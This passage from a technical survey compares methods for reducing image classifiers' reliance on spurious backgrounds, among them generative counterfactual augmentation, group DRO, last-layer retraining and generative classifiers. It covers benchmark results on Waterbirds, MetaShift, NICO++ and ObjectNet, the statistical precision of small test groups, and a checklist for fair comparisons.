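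3. A ResNet-50 that already knows ImageNet trains for ten epochs with the contrastive loss. Each pair consists of two of the four edits of one object, with light random alterations.
4. The network then trains as a classifier for six epochs. The first two give every combination of class and background equal weight, and the other four use group DRO. The last layer learns at the full rate, the last block before it at half that rate, and the earlier layers at a tenth.

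In the third step, the generator produces both pictures in a pair, so its traces count as content. These traces should do little harm there because they are about equally common in all classes.

The tests used Waterbirds and two smaller tasks, one from MetaShift and one from NICO++. In the MetaShift task, the training pictures show cats on sofas and beds and dogs near benches and bicycles, while the test pictures show both animals on shelves. The NICO++ task is to distinguish foxes from wolves. Its training settings are "grass", "outdoor", "rock" and "water", and its test settings are "autumn" and "dim", which the prompts deliberately left out.

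The table gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-group accuracy, in percent, over three runs. The second column shows whether a method used group labels for training and for validation. LISA blends images from different environments or classes.

| | Group labels | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no / no | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | yes / yes | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
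| LISA | yes / yes | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 59.8 ± 2.3 | 81.9 ± 2.2 |
| DFR | no / yes | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| DaC | no / yes | 92.4 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 3.2 |
| DDB | no / yes | 88.4 ± 1.8 | 78.2 ± 2.2 | 80.9 ± 4.6 |
| Cross-variant | yes / yes | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

The cross-variant method has the highest mean on all three datasets, but on Waterbirds and NICO++ it leads the best rival by only 0.1 points, far less than the variation between runs. Those rivals, DaC and DFR, also don't need group labels for the training images. On MetaShift the lead is 3.4 points, a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive with three runs per method. That lead would shrink to half a point if one used the results reported by DDB's developers, which would also put DDB ahead on Waterbirds.

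Yadav and colleagues then removed one component at a time on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell to 89.6% without the contrastive stage, to 87.7% without the two epochs of equal weighting, and to 85.8% with a single learning rate for all layers. They explain the last result as fast learning overwriting what the network learned in the contrastive stage. That is plausible, but slow learning may also preserve features learned from ImageNet. A run with a single learning rate and no contrastive stage would help separate the two explanations.

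The edits alone may have failed to improve on plain group DRO because of incorrect group labels. The method is supposed to assign each edit to the group its prompt describes, which would give about 2,200 pictures of waterbirds on land. The published count is 280, exactly five times the original 56, as if every edit had stayed in the group of its source picture. If training used those labels, the "waterbird on land" group contained many birds on water, and group DRO gave extra weight to the wrong pictures. The error may be only in the table of counts, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the labels used in training.

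### The same generated images with and without pairing

In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran a comparison on chest X-rays and mammograms that shows whether the benefit comes from the pairs or just from having more images. The confounded feature is the scanner, which changes how an image looks in ways that cropping and brightness adjustments do not imitate.

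Their generator is a hierarchical variational autoencoder. It first infers everything about a picture that is not determined by the scanner, then changes the scanner variable and redraws the picture with the rest held fixed. CF-SimCLR pairs each real picture with a generated version of it from a randomly chosen scanner, or with the real picture itself if the original scanner is chosen. It then applies SimCLR's usual alterations to both. The control, SimCLR+, uses the same real and generated pictures but treats each as a separate example.

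PadChest, the main X-ray dataset, comes from two scanners. The mammograms come from five scanners, one of which produced about 90% of the images. To test the representations, the experimenters froze each network and trained only a final layer on varying numbers of labelled images. The table shows how many points of AUROC CF-SimCLR gained over SimCLR when labels were scarce.

| Task and scanner | Labelled pictures | Gain |
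|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, PadChest "Imaging" | 3,249 | 2.5 |
| Pneumonia, PadChest "Phillips" | 3,249 | 0.6 |
| Breast density, Clearview CSm | 2,230 | 3 |
| Breast density, Senographe Pristina | 2,230 | 1.3 |
| Breast density, new hospitals in Vietnam | 560 to 1,121 | 4 to 6 |

CF-SimCLR also consistently beat SimCLR+, which improved on plain SimCLR for only some scanners. This is the best evidence so far that pairing itself helps. The advantage shrank as the number of labels grew, especially when the whole network was retrained. A version based on DINO-v2, which trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself, made similar gains but was slightly worse than its baseline in two of the tests on external X-rays.

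A simple classifier could still identify the scanner from the mammogram representations with 68% balanced accuracy, compared with 85% for SimCLR and 87% for SimCLR+. Guessing among five scanners gives 20%, so pairing removed only part of the scanner information. The generator is one likely reason, because a separate classifier assigned only 77% of the generated mammograms to the requested scanner.

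Roschewitz and colleagues compared their original generator with a worse one (49%) and a better one (96%). Even with the worse one, CF-SimCLR matched or beat SimCLR. The better one added between 0.5 and 4 points on the rarest scanner but nothing on some others, and they suggest that about 80% is enough. All three generators preserved the anatomy well. The generator also needs little compute, making over a million mammograms in less than seven hours on one consumer graphics card.

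The same method works for other features. When the images in each pair differed in the patient's apparent sex, pneumonia detection for women improved by 2 points on PadChest and 5 on another collection, with few labels. On a third collection, the difference between men and women shrank partly because results for men got slightly worse.

### Reweighting groups and separating the sources

When some training images are generated, group reweighting has to account for their source, because a network can distinguish real images from generated ones. Qraitem and colleagues therefore define each group by class, background and source, which doubles the number of groups. When they added a balanced generated set to the real images, worst-group accuracy, averaged over three datasets and several strengths of correlation, was 52.6% with ERM and 69.0% with methods that correct for groups.

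Their own approach, generated pictures first and real ones afterwards, reached 70.3% without any reweighting, and group DRO or resampling in the second stage added about three points. The order matters. On SpuCo Animals, a set of dogs and birds with confounded backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was:

| Training pictures | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6 |
| Generated only | 51.2 |
| Real, then generated | 59.6 |
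| Generated, then real | 72.6 |

The images used in the first stage also have to be balanced. On faces, pretraining on generated images with the same correlation as the real images gave 69.6%, compared with 82.3% for balanced generated images.

### Networks that disagree

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) present DiffDiv in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. Unlike all the methods above, it does not require someone to decide which feature to change. It is meant for the hardest case, in which several features predict the label perfectly.

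It first trains a small diffusion model on the confounded pictures and stops early. At that point the model draws recognisable pictures but still mixes features in combinations it has never seen. With more training it reproduces the data almost exactly, correlations included, and the new combinations disappear. DiffDiv then trains 100 small networks together. They learn the labels of the real pictures while a second loss term pushes their answers apart on 3,000 generated pictures without labels. In one version, with f_i as the output of network i and f̄ as the average output, the total is

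$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} - \gamma\,\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big\lVert f_i(\tilde x) - \bar f(\tilde x)\big\rVert_1$$

If colour always matches shape in the real images, networks that make different predictions for a generated heart in the wrong colour must be using different features.

Scimeca and colleagues counted how many of the 100 networks stopped relying mainly on the easiest feature. None did without the second term. The table gives the best result from five measures of disagreement, and compares generated pictures with real ones in which the features were uncorrelated.

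| Pictures | Easiest feature | Generated | Real, uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Colour | 11% | 16% |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity | 23% | 38% |
| CelebA | Pale skin | 9% | 14% |

The DiffDiv abstract describes this as enough to remove the dependence on shortcuts, but between 77% and 91% of the networks still relied on the shortcut. Making the networks disagree also lowered their average accuracy on ordinary validation pictures. In the settings behind the "Generated" column, it fell from 100% to about 78% for the shapes, from 92% to 82% on UTKFace, and from 86% to 65% on CelebA, where guessing gives 50%. Finding the few useful networks among the hundred also requires labelled pictures that break the correlation. DiffDiv is more useful for revealing that other predictive features exist than for producing a classifier.

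### Replacing the regions a model relies on

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Sufficient Learn?*, also leave the choice of feature to the model. Their method, subset-selected counterfactual augmentation (SS-CA), divides a training picture into regions and looks for a small set S whose removal makes the model switch from the true class y to its closest rival r. It adds one region at a time, choosing whichever most increases

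$$\lambda_1\big[f_r(\text{without } S) + 1 - f_r(\text{only } S)\big] + \lambda_2\big[1 - f_y(\text{without } S) + f_y(\text{only } S)\big]$$

Here f_r and f_y are the model's confidence in the two classes. SS-CA fills the chosen regions with background from another picture, keeps the original label, and trains on both the original and edited images. SCGS, from Li and colleagues, instead keeps the region that misled the model and repaints the rest.

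SS-CA raised accuracy from 89.5% to 91.1% on ordinary photographs, from 60.9% to 62.6% on art and cartoons, and from 57.6% to 59.1% on sketches when CLIP's image network was frozen and only a final layer was trained on 100 ImageNet classes. On all 1,000 classes, the gains were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. The gain depends on how the regions are found. A version that used Grad-CAM heat maps to find them scored 89.1% on ordinary photographs, slightly below the baseline.

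SS-CA treats the regions it finds as shortcuts, but a region can determine the model's prediction because it shows the object. If the model recognises a duck by its bill, SS-CA replaces the bill and keeps the label "duck", which makes the water around the duck more useful for predicting the label. The tests can't rule this out, because none of them measures reliance on a known confounded feature. Similar gains on familiar and unfamiliar pictures suggest that SS-CA mostly teaches a model to use more of the picture. For a confounded background, restricting the search to regions outside the object would be safer.

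### How many generated images to use

What matters is the share g of the total loss that comes from edits, which depends on both their number and their weight. In the coast and forest example, the background matches the label in 95% of the originals and 50% of flawless edits, so overall it matches in a share

$$0.95 - 0.45\,g$$

If all images have equal weight, one edit per original lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.45, four edits lower it to 0.18, and nine lower it to 0.09. SS-CA adds the average loss over the originals to the average loss over the edits, so the edits' share of the total weight, g, is one half however many edits there are. Multiplying the edits' average by 0.2, which is within the range GenInt used, reduces g to one sixth and leaves a correlation of 0.75.

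These figures assume that the network can't recognise edits. If it can, the ratio matters less than whether the two sources are separated or paired.

Neither of the studies that mix real and generated pictures most systematically varied the ratio. Yadav and colleagues made four edits per picture throughout, and Qraitem and colleagues used as many generated pictures as it took to even out the groups. A sensible start is therefore to edit every picture into every background, try g at about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and compare the results on real validation pictures with enough exceptions in them. Three patterns point to a bad choice:

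- *Too few edits.* Real exceptions, such as waterbirds in forests, still do much worse than the common combinations, and a higher g narrows the difference.
- *Too many edits.* Accuracy on edited pictures keeps rising while accuracy on real ones falls, even for the common combinations.
- *A problem with mixing.* More edits improve the edited exceptions but not the real ones, or the representation separates real pictures from edits of the same kind of object.

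The engineer should choose by worst-group accuracy on real pictures, because the difference between edited and real pictures is not a reliable score by itself. On SpuCo Animals, filling up only the rare groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.7% on generated pictures and 59.5% on real ones, a difference of nine points. Training in two stages gave 89.2% and 72.6%, a larger difference but a much better classifier. If the dataset contains no real exceptions, such as ducks in a forest, no validation score can show whether the ratio is right, and someone will have to photograph a few.

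## Testing under distribution shift against fair baselines

A classifier that has stopped using the background should do better on images where background and label are unrelated. Most benchmarks for distribution shift also change other things, and some don't change the background at all, so a higher score can have several explanations.

### What each benchmark changes

ObjectNet has about 50,000 photographs in 313 classes (*Finetune Like You Pretrain*, 2026). ImageNet mostly shows objects from usual angles in usual places, and ObjectNet changes angle, pose and background, so it tests whether a model relies on those features. But it changes all three at once, and a chair photographed from below may be hard to recognise even for a model that ignores backgrounds.

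| Benchmark | What changes | What stays the same | Tests a confounded feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Angle, pose and background together | The kinds of object | Partly |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, fog and other damage | Object, angle and background | No |
| ImageNet-V2 | The sample of photographs | The way of collecting them | No |
| ImageNet-9 | The background behind a cut-out object | The object's pixels | Yes |
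| MetaShift, cats and dogs | The furniture | The animals | Yes, strongly |
| NICO++, foxes and wolves | Season and light | The animals | Weakly |
| PACS | Drawing style | The seven classes | Mostly not |
| iWildCam (WILDS) | The camera site | The task | Yes |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | The hospital and its stains | The task | Mostly not |
| FMoW (WILDS) | The period and region of satellite images | The task | Partly |

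ImageNet-V2 resembles ImageNet so closely that *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats it as familiar data. In PACS, every class appears in every style, so style is a weak clue to the class. A classifier trained only on photographs can't use style as a clue, because the style never varies. PACS mainly tests whether a model recognises objects, such as elephants, when fur and shading are missing.

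Yadav and colleagues' counts for their two smaller tasks show how much "spurious correlation" benchmarks can differ. In MetaShift, the surroundings predict the label in all 1,123 training pictures, so a model that has learned "indoors means cat" will misclassify the dogs on shelves.

In the NICO++ task, the setting only weakly predicts the animal. The rule "fox on grass, wolf anywhere else" is right on 1,268 of the 2,006 training pictures (63%), compared with 55% for always answering "wolf". The task therefore measures how well a model performs in new settings more than whether it has stopped relying on a shortcut.

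WILDS is a collection of datasets from real applications. In iWildCam, the trees at a camera site are a confounded feature. In Camelyon17, labels are balanced in every hospital, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the label. A gain on Camelyon17 shows that a classifier handles unfamiliar stains, which matters a lot in practice, but it doesn't show that the classifier has stopped relying on a confounded feature.

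### ObjectNet scores after large-scale pretraining

GenInt's best result on ObjectNet was 39.4%. Networks pretrained on web-scale data now reach more than twice that, without any attempt to randomise backgrounds.

A common test is the *linear probe*, which freezes the pretrained network and trains a single final layer on ImageNet. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) compares many networks this way. The paper's own network, Xray, learned from social-media images and videos with hashtags and captions. Perception Encoder learned from captioned web images, and the two DINO networks learned from unlabeled images. The figures are percent accuracy.

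| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 66.4 |
| ViT-22B, trained on labels | 89.5 | 83.2 | 74.3 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Xray | 89.3 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

ViT-22B has the highest scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but is 9.5 points behind Xray on ObjectNet, though ViT-22B's figures come from a slightly different test procedure. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, accuracy rose by about one point on ImageNet and by almost 13 on ObjectNet. *DINOv3* (2025) also emphasises the ObjectNet gain. Pretraining therefore brings improvements that ImageNet accuracy barely reflects.

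The other common test is *zero-shot* classification, in which a model matches each picture to written class names and needs no training on ImageNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2% on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the highest score in its comparison. That model has 1.9 billion parameters in its image network and was pretrained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures. Smaller versions with 0.3 billion and 0.1 billion parameters scored 84.7% and 71.9%. Further training on captioned videos added only about one point to the largest model's score, so most of the progress comes from large networks and varied data. A collection of 5.4 billion pictures probably includes many chairs seen from below, in which case ObjectNet is no longer much of a distribution shift.

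The 88.2% and the 83.8% are not directly comparable. The same network, Perception Encoder, has a zero-shot accuracy of 79.0% on all 313 classes, nine points below the 88.2%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces contradictory findings about such models to details of the test procedure like these. Some procedures discard answers outside the class list, and others offer wrong options that are too easy to rule out. Such details could easily account for a few points, but the move from 39.4% to over 80% is too large for them to explain.

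### Large pretrained models still use backgrounds

These models may still use backgrounds despite their high ObjectNet scores. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects of 918 ImageNet classes out of their photographs and pasted them onto 1,137 backgrounds from which the original object had been erased. They then measured how accuracy changes as the pasted object becomes less like the erased one.

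Their measure of distance comes from the final layers of trained classifiers. Each class i has a list of weights u_i in that layer, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

averaged over ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale. A hen is close to other birds and far from a television.

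All 35 tested models lost accuracy as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 points from the nearest pairs to the farthest. CLIP showed the same decline. On backgrounds with no object, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Pasted objects have visible edges, and some objects are harder to recognise than others, but the decline remained after Bersch and colleagues controlled for position, size, the individual object and background, and the sharpness of the edge. A more serious worry is that the test is circular, because the distance used to predict classifiers' mistakes is itself defined using classifiers. Distances based on networks trained without labels gave the same decline once a linear classifier had been fitted to their features. Distances based on a dictionary-like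 hierarchy of words did not, so the effect depends on how classes look and not simply on what they mean. The effect also varied by scene, with natural backgrounds mostly making unrelated objects harder to recognise and some indoor and street scenes making them easier.

In one vision transformer, many of the patches in a misclassified picture still indicated the correct object. Bersch and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points with a procedure that reread the patches, but they measured this gain on the pictures they had used to develop the procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues' test with plain grey backgrounds gave similar evidence for Waterbirds. If a network already represents the object, changing how it uses that information may be enough, and this requires no generated pictures.

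### Two rivals that generate nothing

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) changes which images count most during training. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group, such as waterbirds on land, currently does worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates it after each batch according to the group's loss L_g:

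$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\,e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

Suppose the step size η is 0.01, the value Yadav and colleagues used, and the loss is 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for landbirds on land. Each update increases the weight of the first group relative to the second by about 2%. If the losses stay the same, the ratio of their weights is 6.7 times as large after 100 updates.

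Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and usually for the validation images too. It also stops working once a network has memorised the training set, because every group's loss is then near zero. Early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights prevents this. Mislabelled images in a small group are also a risk, because their high loss increases the group's weight in training.

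*Last-layer retraining*, the method behind the DFR results in earlier tables, keeps the features that ERM has learned. It freezes every layer except the last and fits a new last layer on held-out pictures with equal numbers from every group. The background no longer predicts the label in those pictures, so training tends to favor features that describe the bird. Only the held-out pictures need group labels. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background, which allows a balanced set of 532 pictures. Fitting one layer to them takes far less computation than repainting thousands of backgrounds.

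DFR nearly matched Yadav and colleagues' generative method on Waterbirds, so anyone with a few hundred labelled exceptions should try DFR before setting up a generator.

Group DRO and last-layer retraining can do little without pictures that break the correlation. Group DRO, for example, can't raise the weight of an empty group. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a version of Waterbirds that contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. If the task changed from naming the bird to naming the background, the pictures and numerical labels would stay the same, but the bird would become the spurious feature. Someone therefore has to specify that the task is about birds. The paper's method gets this information from the word "bird", using CLIP to find the parts of each picture that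 match it.

A generative intervention supplies the same information by creating the missing combinations. On MetaShift, whose training set has no exceptions, the three methods in Yadav and colleagues' comparison that create new combinations of object and background beat group DRO by 11 to 15 points. On Waterbirds, where exceptions exist, the same three methods scored between three points below group DRO and one point above it. These results are the clearest sign in these comparisons that generated or recombined images are worth the effort mainly when the training set has no exceptions.

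### Using the generator as the classifier

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use a generative model to classify pictures directly. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the picture. A *generative classifier* learns p(x | y), the probability of the picture given each label, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; p_\theta(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

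The classifier adds random noise to the test picture and uses a diffusion model to predict that noise twice, once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". It repeats this with 100 noise samples and chooses the label that gives the smaller average error.

An ordinary classifier can get 95% of the Waterbirds training set right from the background. The argument is that its loss on those images then shrinks to almost nothing, so they no longer teach it about birds. A generative model has to model the whole image, including the bird, and can always improve its fit a little. Li and colleagues checked this on a text task by measuring how strongly individual examples changed the model. The influence of common examples quickly vanished for the ordinary classifier but stayed about the same throughout training for the generative one.

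They tested on five datasets and trained every classifier from scratch. They chose all settings by accuracy on familiar data, reasoning that engineers rarely know in advance which shift will occur. The text task, CivilComments, is to detect toxic comments. "Best rival" means the best of three methods that try to correct for spurious features or class imbalance without group labels.

| | Measure | ERM | Best rival | Generative |
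|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | worst group | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | worst group | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | worst region, new period | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | worst group | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier came first on all five datasets, though it led by only half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments, its accuracy on familiar data was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ERM. Its result for the new hospital in Camelyon17 is impressive but varies a lot between runs, and a generative model 5.5 times as large did worse than the small one.

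The 79.4% on Waterbirds is well below the results of around 92% for DFR and others, which started from ImageNet weights and used group labels. It is only a few points above the best ERM results with pretraining. The method isn't trained entirely from scratch either, because its diffusion model works on images compressed by a network that was pretrained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 61.7%, so more than a third of the 47-point gain over ERM seems to depend on the pretrained network. On Camelyon17 the simple compression did better, at 93.8%, and Li and colleagues conclude that pretraining has no consistent effect.

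They also examined whether model size or the extra task of modelling the input could explain the generative models' advantage. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 only 26 million, but larger ResNets didn't close the gap. On the text task, training an ordinary classifier to model the text as well left its worst-group accuracy at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative version. The benefit therefore comes from modelling the input *given the label*.

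It may seem odd that this works, since a generator trained on confounded pictures learns the confounding. The generator does learn that waterbirds are rarely on land, and counts a forest as evidence against "waterbird". It gets the exceptions right if the bird is even stronger evidence. Li and colleagues study this with a simple model in which a core feature equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise of standard deviation σ, and a spurious feature equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Linear discriminant analysis, an old generative classifier, gives each independent feature a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class:

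$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{1.6}{0.36} \approx 4.4$$

The core weight is about 89 when σ = 0.15, twenty times the spurious weight, and 5.6 when σ = 0.6, only slightly larger than the spurious weight. In the paper's simulations, which also included many pure-noise features, the generative classifier did much better than ordinary logistic regression on the exceptions when σ was 0.15. When σ was 0.6, it did worse, even on familiar data.

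Generative classifiers thus favour whichever feature agrees with the label most consistently. In the coast and forest example, where the background is right 95% of the time and the bird's shape 90%, a perfect generative classifier would still rely on the background. It should do much better on sharp photographs of whole birds. The method requires no list of confounded features, but classifying each picture in a two-class task takes 200 passes through a large network, and the computation increases with the number of classes. Li and colleagues say this is too much computation to be practical at present.

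### How much a small lead means

Waterbirds has 5,794 test pictures, but worst-group accuracy depends on only a few of them. The test set has 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each. For a group of n pictures and an accuracy p, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.92\times 0.08}{642}} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 points. A different sample of 642 waterbirds could easily have given 91% or 93%. A lead of 0.2 points corresponds to 1.3 pictures.

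Comparing two classifiers on the same pictures is somewhat more precise, because only the pictures that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If there are 30 such pictures and the classifiers are equally good, the difference has a standard error of about √30 ≈ 5.5 pictures, or 0.9 points. One classifier would need to lead by roughly 11 pictures, or 1.7 points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

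The smaller benchmarks are worse:

| Smallest test group | Pictures | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on either background | 642 | 92% | 1.1 points |
| MetaShift: cats on shelves | 201 | 82% | 2.7 points |
| NICO++: foxes in dim light | 113 | 87% | 3.2 points |

Repeating the training doesn't remove this error. When a table gives 92.5 ± 0.3 over three runs, the 0.3 measures how much the result varies with the random start of training, but all three runs use the same 642 pictures. Validation sets also add noise. NICO++ has 20 validation pictures of foxes in dim light, so one picture changes that group's accuracy by five points and can decide which settings are chosen.

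### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. *Start every method from the same network.* Pretraining can matter more than the method under test. Published worst-group accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds range from 32.2% without pretraining to 74.6%. Where possible, include a current pretrained network with last-layer retraining. Targeted augmentation still improved CLIP, for example, but by much less than it improved smaller networks.

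2. *Give every method the same training time and the same tuning.* This includes the baseline, whose learning rate alone can change how much it relies on a shortcut. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher rates, up to the point where training breaks down, made networks more robust on several datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds. They explain this by the size of the network's outputs, which grow quickly at high rates and make its mistakes more confident. Suppose a network goes by the background and 5% of the pictures are exceptions. If its score for the class it chooses exceeds the other by 2, the exceptions account for 47% of the total loss. If the margin is 6, they account for 99%, and training concentrates on them much as group DRO would.

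3. *Use the same ordinary augmentation.* In the GenInt experiments on ObjectNet, it made more difference than GenInt did.

4. *Count the labels and the human work.* A method that uses group labels for training belongs beside group DRO, and one that uses them only for validation belongs beside DFR. Prompts that name the confounded feature also supply group information, even if nobody has labelled an image.

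5. *Keep the test environment out of the prompts, the generator and the validation set.* Yadav and colleagues kept the NICO++ test settings out of their prompts but not out of their validation pictures, and their MetaShift validation pictures all show shelves, as the test pictures do. Every method tuned on such pictures has had some help from the test environment. DFR may have had more than the others, because it normally trains its last layer on the validation set. For a large text-to-image model, nobody can realistically rule out that its training data resembled the test set. A useful control is to train a rival on real pictures retrieved from the same source.

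6. *Include generated pictures without the intervention.* An equal number of plain samples from the same generator shows how much of a gain comes simply from having more pictures.

7. *Repeat the whole procedure with several seeds.* The repeats should include new generated pictures as well as new training runs.

8. *Report group sizes and average accuracy beside the worst group.* Readers can then work out the standard error and see what the gain cost on familiar pictures.

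A comparison that meets all eight conditions can still lead to the wrong choice of model for a particular use. Xray's developers found that models with leading scores on public benchmarks did not consistently do better on their company's own search and advertising tasks. For a bird classifier meant for a new coast, a few hundred labelled photographs taken there and kept out of training and tuning would be a better final test than any public set.
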